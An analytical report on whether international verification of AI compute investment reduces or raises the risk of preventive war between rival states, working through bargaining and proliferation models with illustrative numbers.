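# Whether verifying AI investment stabilizes rivalry or invites preventive action

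## What is being monitored and why a rival might act first

Verification of AI investment means that one state or an inspectorate checks what another state declares or promises about its capacity to build advanced artificial intelligence. It has gained attention because many in the United States describe AI as a race with China, and because researchers have proposed agreements under which each country would limit its program and let the other check. Many of them expect that a government able to see what its rival is building will have less reason to attack it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes a deterrence regime called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which rivals answer any bid for AI dominance with sabotage. It credits transparency and verification with "reducing the risk of sabotage or preemptive attacks". Arms control scholars have long worried that verification could instead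 encourage an attack, because an inspector who confirms that a data center holds no forbidden project also learns where the building stands and what it depends on.

### Compute as a sign of future power

A rival would mostly watch compute, meaning the specialized chips, data centers and electric power that developers use to train and run AI systems. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in AI development between two rival countries and treats compute as the main input of a frontier lab, a company that builds the most capable models. Such a lab splits its chips between serving customers, research on stronger models and research on safety, and it can move chips from one use to another. Gan assumes, for illustration, that four times the research compute doubles the pace of progress at a given level of capability. Few people in the field doubt that more compute speeds up progress,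 which is why analysts read a large stock of chips as a sign of stronger AI to come.

Compute also takes a long time to acquire. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, identifies chip production as a binding constraint on the buildout, since new manufacturing capacity takes years to add. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that a large American data center project needs about 24 months from approval to running chips, although OpenAI powered up the first phase of its Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, in 13. When a rival spots a newly approved site, the site is therefore usually a year or two from running chips.

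Compute is much weaker evidence of intent. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the industry, judges that most AI compute probably does not go to the frontier labs. A data center may be running models for customers or training a system that a foreign military would fear, and the two uses look the same from outside.

### The buildout in 2026

Five American companies expect to spend up to $828 billion on capital investments in 2026. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, took the figure from their earnings releases and calls: $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Alphabet, about $170 billion at Microsoft, up to $145 billion at Meta and up to $88 billion at SpaceX, which now includes the AI developer xAI. By comparison, the United States is spending roughly $1 trillion on defense this fiscal year. Not all of the $828 billion buys AI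 hardware, because Amazon also builds warehouses and SpaceX builds rockets. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that companies and governments worldwide are spending almost $1 trillion on data centers this year.

The stock of computing power has grown faster than most military arsenals ever have. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that global AI capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, reaching the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a common unit. Additions have recently grown a little more slowly, with the computing power of the chips sold each quarter doubling about every nine months, according to an estimate in Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

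Most of this capacity is in the United States, which held about three-quarters of the performance of the world's AI clusters in May 2025, by Epoch AI's count. China held 15%. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* (October 2026) uses customs records to trace where chips went, and estimates that 72% of AI compute since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. The first estimate measures a stock of known clusters and the second a flow of chips over several years, so their rough agreement on the American share is reassuring. The Chinese share is less certain. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its own Chinese figures as lower bounds because so little is public about the country's computing infrastructure, and Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025.

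Companies, not governments, own most of the hardware. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of it at the end of 2025. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) doubt that corporate ownership would stop a foreign military from treating the hardware as American power, because the US government can buy strategic capabilities from independent firms and may grow closer to them. Even if the links stay weak, a rival may believe they are strong. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers saw AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, as connected to American state power.

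### Monitoring and verification

In this report, the investing state is the one whose investment may shift power in its favor, and the watching state is the rival that observes it. Monitoring means gathering any information about what the investing state builds or does, with or without its consent. The watching state can use its own means, such as satellites, intercepted communications, agents and intrusions into computer networks, without the investing state's consent and perhaps without its knowledge.

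Much of the information is also public. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* describes a database that outsiders assembled from earnings reports, company disclosures, analyst coverage and media reports, and nearly every figure given above comes from similar sources. Less is published about China, however. The Federal Reserve charted planned AI clusters through 2030 but left China out for lack of information. A planner in Beijing can read about much of the American buildout in the financial press, but a planner in Washington has no equivalent source on China's.

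Verification is monitoring to check whether a state's declarations are true and its promises kept. A state can do some of this with satellites alone, but it will often need the owner's cooperation to learn what the chips inside a building are being used for. Gan's example is Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, for the United States and China to pause frontier development in 2035. Each side would declare its compute, inspectors would count chips and audit data centers, and developers would carry out training runs only in audited clusters. No such agreement exists. Under the plan, each government would consent to the other having far better information than it has now, and the improvement would be greatest in what the United States knows about China.

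### Preventive action

Preventive action is sabotage, a strike or a war that a state undertakes to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. Preemption is a response to an attack that the state believes is imminent. Israel's 1967 strike on Egyptian forces massing in the Sinai is the usual example of preemption, and its 1981 bombing of Iraq's Osiraq reactor, years before any Iraqi bomb could have existed, is a standard case of prevention. Writers on AI often use "preemptive" for both, but most of what they fear is preventive, because a half-built data center poses no immediate threat.

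A rival's least visible option is covert cyber sabotage, such as corrupting a training run or tampering with a cooling system so that the damage looks like a fault. The more violent options are, in increasing order, physical sabotage of power lines or chip shipments, open strikes on data centers, and a war started while the rival's odds of winning are still good. The more violent options do not necessarily require more information. A cyber operation may require detailed knowledge of the systems inside a building, a missile strike needs little more than coordinates, and a government set on general war might need neither.

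Data centers are already military targets, though so far in a war that began for other reasons. Phillips-Robins and colleagues mention that an Iranian Shahed drone struck an Amazon Web Services data center and that Iran's military publicly threatened AI infrastructure, including OpenAI's Stargate site in the United Arab Emirates. The strike and threats were not attempts to halt a shift in power through AI, but they show that a state can reach data centers with cheap weapons and is willing to name them as targets.

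### The commitment problem

War destroys things that the two sides could have divided, so some peaceful bargain should leave both better off. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gives two reasons why governments that understand this still fight. The first is that states have private information about their strength and resolve, and reasons to misrepresent it. Better monitoring might help with this. The second is the commitment problem, a state's inability to make a binding promise about what it will do once it is stronger or better informed, which monitoring may not help solve at all.

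Suppose two rivals share something worth 10 a year for ten years, or 100 in total. If they went to war now, the winner would get all of it, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. The watching state would have a 60% chance of winning, so war is worth 60 − 10 = 50 to it and 40 − 10 = 30 to the investing state. A peaceful split of 60 to 40 would leave both better off than war.

In a year, however, the investing state's new AI systems will cut the watching state's chance of victory to 20%. A war over the remaining nine years of the stake, worth 90, will then be worth only 18 − 10 = 8 to the watching state, so the investing state will not need to concede more than 8. Before the shift, it can concede at most the first year's 10. Waiting is therefore worth at most 10 + 8 = 18 to the watching state, while fighting today is worth 50.

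The investing state would like to promise the missing 50 out of the later years, which would leave it with 40 instead of the 30 it expects from war. But a year later, keeping the promise would still be worth 40, while a war would be worth 72 − 10 = 62, so the investing state would break its promise. The watching state attacks because it can foresee this.

The states in the example have accurate information, so war would still come even if inspectors verified every number. It comes because the shift in power is so large. If the watching state's chance of victory had fallen only to 58%, waiting would have been worth up to 52, and peace would have held. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that large, rapid shifts in power underlie both preventive wars and preemptive attacks. He adds that some pairs of states would fight even with complete information, and that learning more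 about each other, as monitoring allows, brings them closer to war. He interprets the approach of the Second World War partly in this way, with Britain growing more confident about what Hitler wanted and concluding that it could not accommodate him.

### Growth and decisions to invest

Theorists call the shift in the example exogenous because it does not come from any choice the rivals are bargaining over. Such a shift might occur when one economy outgrows another. An endogenous shift results from a state's own decision to invest, for instance in a weapons program, and a rival can try to deter that decision.

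The difference changes the outcome. Suppose the rival's odds fall only if the investing state builds. The investing state keeps its 40 if it refrains, but is left with 30 if it builds and the rival notices in time and attacks. It will refrain if it expects the rival to notice. The case for monitoring as a stabilizer starts with Debs and Monteiro (2014), who argue in *Known Unknowns* that most large, rapid shifts are of this kind, and that perfect transparency about the investment keeps the peace while hidden investment can provoke a strike even without conclusive evidence.

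Compute does not fit neatly into either category. Much of the American buildout is commercial growth, and a threat of war over every new data center in Virginia would not be believable. A decision to gather a large share of the country's AI chips for a single state-backed training effort would be closer to an arms program, and a rival could hope to deter it. Because the buildings might be identical in both cases, counting chips would not be enough to detect the kind of investment a rival might try to deter.

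### What a rival believes

All of this assumes that advanced AI would greatly shift power. Whether it would give any state a decisive advantage is disputed, and Patell and Guest consider it far from clear that such an advantage is possible. Fearon himself is doubtful. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) report in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that he argues countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even against a superintelligent system. But a watching state acts on its own estimate. Rendall and colleagues warn that even unjustified fears of a first strike could make states quick to shoot in a crisis. In the worked example, the watching state would have attacked even if its forecast of 20% had been wrong.

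### The two uses of the same information

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) describes an ideal verification process as one that would reveal only whether a state complies with an agreement. Actual inspections reveal more. To confirm that a site holds 100,000 chips rather than 300,000, an inspector has to know the address, enter the halls, and probably see the power supply and cooling. If the inspector also checks what the chips are doing, the watching state may learn how far the work has advanced and how many months remain before stopping it would make no difference. Fearon noted that states hide their capabilities when disclosure would leave them militarily vulnerable. A government that is complying with the agreement could refuse inspectors for that reason alone.

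A single visit can therefore reassure a rival that feared a secret program, but it can also make preventive action easier and more likely to succeed if the rival still decides to act. The questions are when the first effect outweighs the second, and whether anyone can design monitoring that reassures a rival without making preventive action easier.

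## How hidden investment leads to war in proliferation models

The reassuring effect of monitoring is easiest to see in models of nuclear proliferation, where one state secretly decides whether to arm and its rival has to guess. Debs and Monteiro's model has only two periods and takes only school algebra to solve.

### The two-period game

In each period, two states divide something worth 1. The investing state first secretly chooses whether to pay k for a military program. The watching state then receives an intelligence report, which reveals an existing program with probability p and never gives a false alarm. After seeing the report, the watching state either attacks or proposes a division, and the investing state accepts any share at least as large as it could get by fighting.

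If the watching state does not attack in the first period, the new weapons arrive in the second and the two states divide the stake again, this time according to the new balance of power. An attack in the first period stops the program, so the old balance carries over.

Some numbers make the payoffs concrete. They are illustrative and do not come from the article. Suppose that a war today would give the investing state 0.3 and the watching state 0.5. The missing 0.2 is what the war destroys, and this is c. To keep the peace without a program in play, the watching state has to offer 0.3 and can keep 0.7. Once armed, the investing state would get 0.7 from a war, so the watching state would have to concede 0.7. The program therefore moves 0.4 from one side to the other, and this is Δ. In Debs and Monteiro's notation, with T for the investing state ("target"), D for the watching state ("deterrer"),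 0 and 1 for the balance without and with the new weapons, and δ for the weight the states put on the second period:

c = 1 − wT(0) − wD(0)

Δ = δ[wT(1) − wT(0)]

The example sets δ to 1, so both periods count equally. Let the program cost k = 0.1.

### Three conditions for war

War can happen only if the watching state would rather fight than live with the program. If it knows the program exists, attacking brings it 0.5 now and 0.7 later, or 1.2 in total, while holding back brings 0.7 now and 0.3 later, or 1.0 in total. It therefore prefers to attack, as it does whenever Δ is greater than c.

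The investing state also has to want the program. If nobody interferes, building gives it 0.3 now and 0.7 later, minus the cost of 0.1, for a total of 0.9. Without a program it gets 0.6. Absent interference, the state prefers to build whenever the later gain, Δ, is greater than the cost, k.

Finally, the program has to be worth the risk of discovery. If the watching state attacks after every positive report and never after a clean one, building succeeds with probability 1 − p, so it pays when (1 − p)Δ is greater than k. (Any case that meets this condition also meets the previous one, but it is useful to keep them apart, because only this one depends on monitoring.)

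When all three hold, neither state can follow a predictable plan. If the watching state always trusted a clean report, its rival would certainly build. A clean report would then mean only that intelligence had missed the program, and the watching state should attack. But if it attacked after every report, the rival would not build, and the attacks would be pointless. In the only stable outcome, the rival builds with some probability, and the watching state attacks after a clean report with some probability. Neither government has to choose at random, because these probabilities can describe how unsure each is about what the other will do.

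Algebra fixes those probabilities. Let q be the chance that the investing state builds. After a clean report, Bayes' rule puts the chance of a hidden program at q(1 − p)/(1 − qp). Attacking costs c for certain and prevents a loss of Δ if the program is there, so the watching state is undecided exactly when that chance equals c/Δ. Solving for q gives

q = c / [pc + (1 − p)Δ].

Now let r be the chance that the watching state holds back after a clean report. Building succeeds only if intelligence misses the program and the watching state holds back, so the investing state is undecided when (1 − p)rΔ = k, or

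r = k / [(1 − p)Δ].

A strike without clear evidence therefore has probability 1 − r. Combining the two gives an overall chance of war of 1 − k/[pc + (1 − p)Δ].

### Better intelligence and the threshold

With Δ = 0.4, k = 0.1 and c = 0.2, the formulas give the following results.

| Chance of detection (p) | Chance that the state builds | Chance of a strike after a clean report | Chance of war | Share of wars that are mistaken |
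|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 25% |
| 0.7 | 0.77 | 0.17 | 0.62 | 6% |
| just below 0.75 | 0.80 | near 0 | 0.60 | near 0 |
| 0.75 or more | 0 | 0 | 0 | no wars |

Raising the chance of detecting a hidden program from zero to 70% lowers the chance of war by only about 13 percentage points. Raising it another five points eliminates the remaining chance of war. The sudden drop occurs at p = 1 − k/Δ, where p is the chance of detection, k is the program's cost, and Δ is the gain if it goes undetected. At that point, the expected gain from a hidden program no longer exceeds its cost.

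Up to the threshold, the investing state builds more often as detection improves. Better detection makes a clean report more reassuring, so the watching state attacks less often after one. This makes hiding a program more tempting, until the investing state builds often enough to make the watching state suspicious again. In this example, the watching state always puts the chance of a hidden program at 50% after a clean report, because c is half of Δ. The chance that a hidden program survives to shift the balance of power also rises, from 12.5% with no detection to 19% at p = 0.7.

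Partial improvement in monitoring does help states that have not built anything. A state with no program faces a 75% chance of attack when its rival cannot detect programs, and a 17% chance when the rival detects 70% of them (p = 0.7). Debs and Monteiro prove in general that a more informative signal lowers both the probability of war and the share of wars that are mistaken. But most of the remaining wars are against states that were building. At p = 0.7, war is still more likely than not, though counting only mistaken strikes would suggest that monitoring had nearly solved the problem.

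The threshold also depends on the investing state knowing how good its rival's intelligence is, and the model assumes that both sides know p. A government that secretly raises its detection rate to 0.9 will catch more programs, but it will not deter a rival that thinks the rate is still 0.5. This is one advantage of agreed inspections over espionage, because a government can show a rival what its inspectors can find without revealing an agent or a software exploit.

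### Why perfect detection brings peace

If p = 1, a hidden program has no chance of succeeding, so (1 − p)Δ is zero and cannot exceed k. One of the three conditions for war therefore fails, however large the power shift. The hope that transparency about AI investment would prevent a conflict is based on this result.

The peace can take two forms, however. In the worked example Δ is greater than c, so the threat of attack is believable and the investing state never builds. If war would destroy 0.5 instead of 0.2, with everything else unchanged, stopping the program is no longer worth a war. The investing state then builds openly, the watching state does not attack, and the balance of power has shifted by the second period. In this case there is no war whether p is 1 or 0.

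A government that hopes verification will stop a rival's rise should therefore first ask whether it would go to war to prevent that rise. If it would not, perfect monitoring will show the rise more clearly but won't stop it. Such unwillingness to fight seems a realistic possibility between nuclear powers, for whom c could be enormous.

In either form, the investing state loses little when the watching state attacks. The watching state never offers it more than it could get by fighting, so it loses only the k it has already spent. Deterrence therefore needs a high detection rate. If peace were worth more to the investing state than war, as in the earlier example with a 60 to 40 split, it would have more to lose and a lower rate would be enough.

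An investing state that has been caught might also avoid an attack by compensating its rival. In the two-period game, the watching state either makes its usual offer or attacks, but the investing state could accept less in the first period. To make an attack unattractive in the example, it would have to give up just over 0.2 of its 0.3. It would still end up with nearly 0.7 after paying for the program, compared with 0.6 if it had never built. Perfect detection would again bring peace, but the investing state would still rise after compensating its rival.

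### When the new balance lasts

A shift in power could last for decades, which a two-period model describes poorly. Debs and Monteiro also solve a version with no final period, in which the investing state pays k once and enjoys the gain in every later period, so building is much more tempting. If the states value each period at 90% of the one before, and Δ is still 0.4 per period, deterrence requires (1 − p) × 0.4 to be no more than 0.01. This raises the threshold for p from 0.75 to 0.975.

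That figure assumes that the states respond only to current capabilities and the latest report. If they can also reward past restraint, the watching state can give its rival a little more than the rival would get by fighting, for as long as reports stay clean. When an attack would set the program back by five periods, Debs and Monteiro's condition allows such a bargain if the detection rate is at least about 0.88. Patience does not guarantee a bargain, because a patient investing state places more value on the long-term gain from arming and so asks for larger concessions. Those concessions also give the watching state a reason to attack so that it can stop making them.

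For advanced AI, the longer version is probably the better guide, because people who fear a decisive advantage fear that it would be permanent. Detection rates near 0.9 or above are hard to reach with satellites and financial disclosures, especially when the ban covers how chips are used rather than whether they exist.

### A program that also makes money

In the proliferation game, the only reason to pay the investment cost k is to gain power, but data centers also serve customers, which gives a commercial reason to invest. The following extension is not in Debs and Monteiro, but it fits easily into their game.

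Suppose that the investment also yields a commercial return b if it survives, and that an attack would destroy this return along with the program. The investing state now gains Δ + b whenever it gets away with building, so it refrains only if (1 − p)(Δ + b) is no more than k. The threshold becomes

p = 1 − k/(Δ + b).

If b is 0.4, equal to the military gain, the threshold rises from 0.75 to 0.875. A detection rate of 0.75, which brought complete peace in the original example, then leaves an 80% chance of war. The watching state attacks more often after clean reports because its rival has more to gain from building, not because the watching state has become more hostile.

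Above the threshold there is peace, but the investing state gives up a project that would have earned 0.4 for an outlay of 0.1 even without any military value. No government would accept this for its whole AI industry, and a state in this position would have good reason to look for a way to keep the business while reassuring its rival about the military use.

The result changes more drastically if some of the return survives an attack. An attack can't destroy revenue that a company has already collected, or copies of a trained model on servers elsewhere. If what survives is worth more than k, the investing state comes out ahead even when it expects an attack, so it always builds. The watching state knows this without any report, and because Δ is still greater than c, it always attacks. War is therefore certain whether p is 0 or 1. With b at 0.4 and k at 0.1, this happens when more than a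 quarter of the return survives.

Perfect detection then fails to bring peace because no investment decision is left to deter. The shift in power has become exogenous, so the commitment problem returns in full. A settlement could still prevent war. It might limit military uses in a way the rival can check, or provide compensation before the balance shifts.

*A Bargaining Model of Nuclear Weapons Development and Disarmament* (Benson and Wen 2011) distinguishes a "normal" state, which gains little from nuclear weapons, from a "motivated" one, which wants them for intrinsic or instrumental reasons. Only the state knows which type it is, and its rival has to decide whether to pay it to disarm or force it to. In the model, payments work under some circumstances. The same uncertainty would affect AI, because a rival that does not know how profitable a data center would be cannot work out how much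 monitoring would deter a state from building it.

### False alarms

The theorem on perfect detection depends on the assumption that there are no false alarms. The following calculation again goes beyond Debs and Monteiro. It keeps the original numbers but sets detection at 95% and assumes that the report wrongly indicates a program in 5% of the cases where there is none.

False alarms make complete restraint impossible. If the investing state never built, the watching state would know that every alarm was false and would ignore them all. The investing state could then build safely, so it would not hold back. In equilibrium, it builds 5% of the time, and the watching state attacks after about 79% of alarms. The chance of war is 7.5%, and half of those wars are against a state with no program. Without false alarms, a 95% detection rate would guarantee peace.

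Raising detection to 100% hardly changes the chance of war, which is still about 7%. Reducing false alarms from 5% to 1% cuts it to 1.6%. So once detection has passed the threshold, a monitoring agency should spend any additional money on telling innocent activity from illicit activity. This is a problem for verifying AI investment, because the two are hard to tell apart.

In *Economic Origins of War and Peace*, Coe (2012) reaches a compatible conclusion about a more elaborate nuclear model he developed with Muhammet Bas. He argues that false reports about a program's progress would make mistaken wars more likely. False reports would also make agreements harder to enforce, because the rival could not rely on the evidence it needs to punish cheating.

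### Two investing states and unknown intentions

In the two-period game, only one state can arm while the other watches, but the United States and China each do both. If their programs advance at the same speed, the balance of power may hardly move, and Δ could be small even though both investments are huge. Each side would then need to detect a lead, which requires good information about its own program as well as its rival's.

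China and the United States may also differ in how reliably they can detect each other's investment. The American buildout is easier to follow, so China's detection rate might be above the threshold while the American rate is below it. American restraint would then be easy to sustain, but Washington would have reason to suspect a hidden Chinese program and might be the more likely of the two to strike.

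Rivals may not want to remove this uncertainty. In *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War*, Meirowitz and Sartori (2008) study pairs of states that begin with no secrets and then both invest in military capacity before bargaining. Across a large class of such models, each state has an incentive to keep the other guessing about its strength, even though this creates a risk of war. Technically sound monitoring may therefore fail because neither side wants the other to know its strength. When a new weapon is spreading, the danger of war can arise before either side has it. In *Arms Diffusion and War*, Bas and Coe (2011) model how the prospect of a shift in the balance can cause what they call anticipatory war, and Coe mentions the arrival of firearms in pre-colonial societies as a possible case.

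A rival may also be uncertain about what the investing state would do with its advantage. Debs and Monteiro's game leaves out this uncertainty because a stronger state always takes a larger share. Patell and Guest's AI model focuses on it. Everybody knows that the investing state will obtain a decisive strategic advantage unless its rival stops it, but the rival does not know whether the state would use that advantage to violate the rival's sovereignty. The investing state can signal restraint, and the rival then chooses whether to fight a preventive war.

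A perfect count of chips would not help in that game, because nobody is hiding any. In an AI race, Debs and Monteiro's model is the better guide while governments argue about whether a secret project exists. Once a leader is openly pulling ahead, its intentions matter more and the other model fits better. Verification would then have to cover things like command arrangements and limits on use.

The two-period game also assumes that both sides know the size of the shift. *Peaceful Uncertainty* drops this assumption and makes states estimate future power from past and present capabilities. Commitment problems still cause wars, but models that ignore this uncertainty predict too many of them. This is somewhat encouraging for AI, because nobody can say with confidence how much military power a given number of chips will provide in five years.

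### Programs that advance in steps

A country builds a decisive AI advantage through a series of investments. Suppose that the rise of 0.4 comes in five visible steps of 0.08, each costing 0.02, and that an attack blocks the current step and all later ones. The last two steps together are worth 0.16, less than the 0.2 that a war would destroy, so the watching state would tolerate them. It would fight to stop the third step, because the three remaining steps are worth 0.24. The investing state can foresee this, so it takes two steps and stops. Its rival tolerates those two because it expects no more. Perfect detection still brings peace in this small extension of the model, but the investing state gets two-fifths of the full gain, whereas in the one-step game the threat of war would have left it with none.

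Real programs are also uncertain, since research may stall or succeed early. *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe 2016) models a nuclear program with two hurdles, such as enriching uranium and then building a working device. In each period, the investing state has some chance of clearing the next hurdle, and the watching state only sometimes learns which stage the program has reached. Bas and Coe prove that, without an agreement, the investing state always continues its program. If the watching state would fight to stop an advanced program, it waits and attacks either when it learns that the program has cleared the first hurdle or when it has gone too long without news.

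Their formula shows how quickly a lack of news becomes alarming. If a program has a 30% chance of clearing the first hurdle each year and then a 10% chance of clearing the second, one year without news implies a 28% chance that it is in the late stage. That chance rises to 60% after three years and 77% after five. But if the second hurdle is easier, with a 50% chance per year, the chance that the program is in the late stage never rises above 43%, because a program that had got that far would probably have produced a weapon already, and everybody would know about it.

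Coe simulated the model over a range of plausible values and found that better intelligence, meaning a higher chance of learning the program's stage, usually makes war more likely because the watching state more often finds the program at a stage it wants to attack. Mistaken wars, in which the state attacks a program still in the early stage, become much rarer. Where intelligence is poor to begin with, a small improvement can instead encourage proliferation, because the watching state waits longer, hoping to learn more.

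Bas and Coe's result contradicts the two-period result that more information always makes war less likely. The main difference is that in Bas and Coe's model, the investing state gains nothing by stopping without an agreement, and its rival already knows that it has not stopped. The rival instead learns how far the work has advanced, which mostly helps it choose when to attack. Bas and Coe report that a program's progress and intelligence estimates of that progress explain the outcomes of most historical encounters between a proliferating state and a potential attacker, which is some reason to take their model seriously.

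Knowing whether a state is investing at all becomes valuable again once there is an agreement to enforce. In Coe's analysis, a state that has reached the late stage will keep a promise to stop if the expected penalty for cheating outweighs the expected gain. The penalty is the loss of the peace dividend, which is at most what a war would cost both sides. Suppose these costs come to 0.1 a year, nuclear weapons would shift the balance by 0.35, and a cheater has a 20% chance of finishing within a year. The agreement can then hold if the rival has at least a 62.5% chance of noticing the cheating each year. If the chance of finishing within a year is 40%, no detection rate is high enough, because the cheater may already have its weapons by the time the rival can respond.

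Debs and Monteiro exclude this danger by assuming that the watching state always gets a chance to attack before the program matures. Building a new data center usually takes long enough to allow this, but research inside an existing one might not. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a model of competition between AI developers, includes a lag between when a company has a new capability internally and when outsiders can observe it. If the lag exceeds the time a developer needs to turn the capability into a military advantage, even a perfectly accurate report will arrive too late to deter anyone.

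## Knowing that a program exists and knowing how to stop it

In the two-period game, monitoring changes only the chance that the watching state notices a program. Inspectors who walk through a data center learn much more. They get some evidence of whether the rival is making an investment that would shift power (detection knowledge). They may also learn where the parts of the program are and how someone could damage them (targeting knowledge), and how long there is to act before the work yields results (timing knowledge). A state can have any one of these kinds of knowledge without the others.

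### One kind of knowledge without the others

Suppose a state learns from an intercepted order that another government has begun a forbidden training run, without learning which data center is being used. The state knows that the program exists, but could attack only by hitting many data centers or the power grid that feeds them.

Military planners work hard to get from knowing that a program exists to knowing how to stop it. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a study of AI as an instrument of national power, recalls the Cold War lists of aircraft, airfields, missile silos and their supporting facilities. It considers it plausible that states will target clusters of data centers that train and run military systems. Such a list would include more than coordinates, since the paper also covers attacks through space systems, computer networks and supply chains, as well as propaganda that stirs up local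 opposition to a site's power and water projects. An inspector who records where a site's cooling water comes from is therefore collecting information useful for targeting, even if no one requested it.

The opposite case is a site that is easy to find but whose purpose is unclear. A large data center shows up in satellite images, and its owner may advertise it. But according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), verification based on a data center's total power draw fails if the building also runs power-hungry work unrelated to AI. Nuclear history has many such sites. Many of the attacked programs that Fuhrmann studies in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* were officially peaceful and under the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons.

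Finally, a state may know that a program exists but not how far it has progressed. The United States knew about the Soviet bomb program, and Egypt knew about Israel's, long before either succeeded. Bas and Coe point out that the main uncertainty in both cases was about progress. Progress in AI may be even harder to judge. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that assessments of what AI systems can do are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments could look at the same training run and disagree by years about when it will matter.

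### Location as part of the cost of war

Debs and Monteiro deliberately set aside uncertainty about where a program is. In their model, not knowing the location raises c, the amount that a preventive war destroys. This simplification is sensible for their purpose, but it means that their reassuring result compares cases in which p rises and c stays constant.

Uncertainty about a program's location raises c. Suppose the program is in one of five data centers, and the watching state can hit only two before its rival moves the work elsewhere. An attack then has a 40% chance of stopping the program. If the attack costs the watching state 0.2 whether or not it succeeds, and it would lose 0.4 from the power shift, the expected benefit of attacking is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. That is less than 0.2, so attacking isn't worth it. The state's choice is the same as if it could stop the program for certain at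 a cost of 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. If inspectors then reveal which building could house the program, this effective cost falls from 0.5 to 0.2, even though the state's weapons haven't changed.

Better targeting knowledge can lower c in other ways. A state that understands a cooling system may be able to disable it quietly instead of bombing the building, which would kill fewer people and perhaps provoke less retaliation.

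Some verification measures both raise p and lower c. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* discusses keeping AI chips in data centers that do no other work. This would improve detection by making power readings more informative. It would also allow enforcement measures to be applied to AI without disrupting ordinary computing. An attacker would benefit from the same separation, because destroying such a site would do less damage to banks, hospitals and others who rent servers.

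### When detection and the cost of war change together

Both quantities vary in the table below. The power shift is still worth Δ = 0.4 and the program still costs k = 0.1, so deterrence requires a detection rate of at least 0.75. The numbers come from Debs and Monteiro's formulas and are illustrative, not estimates for any real pair of states.

| Situation | p | c | Chance that the state builds | Chance of war | Share of wars that are mistaken |
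|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack costs more than the shift | any | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | no wars |
| Attack barely worth its cost | 0.6 | 0.39 | 0.99 | 0.75 | under 1% |
| Cheaper attack, detection below the threshold | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 17% |
| Cheaper attack, detection above the threshold | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | no wars |
| Cheaper attack, weaker detection | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 25% |
| Very cheap attack, weaker detection | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 50% |

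At c = 0.5, as in the earlier example, the investing state arms and its rival tolerates it. Suppose the two states agree to inspections. The inspectors map every large site, which lowers c to 0.2, but they often can't tell what the chips are doing, so they would catch only 60% of forbidden programs. The chance of war rises from zero to 0.64. If they could catch 80%, the investing state would not arm and there would be no war.

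The detection threshold, 1 − k/Δ, does not contain c, so changing the cost of an attack does not change the detection rate that deterrence needs. In this model, inspections that raise p above 0.75 are safe even if they reveal the location of every cable, but inspections that leave p below 0.75 are safe only if c stays above 0.4.

There are no wars when c is just above 0.4, but just below it the chance of war jumps to about 0.75 at any detection rate short of the threshold. Small leaks of targeting knowledge may therefore have no effect for years and then sharply raise the chance of war, and neither government is likely to know the value of c at which this happens. Real governments judge costs less exactly than the model assumes, so the danger would probably rise over a range of values.

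The two states would also disagree about whether partial monitoring is an improvement. With the payoffs from the earlier example, the investing state gets 0.9 when it can arm in peace and 0.6 once attack becomes worthwhile, whether p is 0.6 or 0.8. The watching state gets 1.0 if it has to tolerate the program, 1.2 in the case with a 64% chance of war, and 1.4 if it can deter. The watching state can therefore want inspections that make war more likely, and the investing state has a reason to refuse them.

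### Cheaper attacks when war is already possible

Targeting knowledge has a different effect on states already at risk of war. At p = 0.5, lowering c from 0.2 to 0.1 makes the watching state willing to attack on weaker suspicion. The investing state therefore builds less often, 40% of the time instead of 67%, and the chance of war falls from 67% to 60%.

This change reduces the number of wars, but it doubles the share fought against states that had built nothing, from 25% to 50%, and raises the chance of a mistaken strike from 0.17 to 0.30. A state that has kept its promise not to build is no safer than before, because its rival still attacks after half of all clean reports. Mistaken strikes become more likely because more states keep that promise. If attacking involved almost no losses for the attacker, the investing state would hardly ever build, and nearly every war would be a mistake.

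With this change, the chance that a hidden program survives to shift the balance of power falls from 17% to 10%. A government afraid of a decisive AI advantage might consider that worth the extra mistakes, but a government thinking of signing an agreement and honoring it would see little benefit in the change.

### How long an attack keeps a rival disarmed

Destroying one data center may delay a program by about two years, roughly the time it takes to build a large site. An attacker with a full inventory of the rival's chips and suppliers might delay it much longer. Debs and Monteiro model the length of the delay in the version of their game that has no final period, where a preventive war removes the target's option to arm for N periods. They call N the effectiveness of the war.

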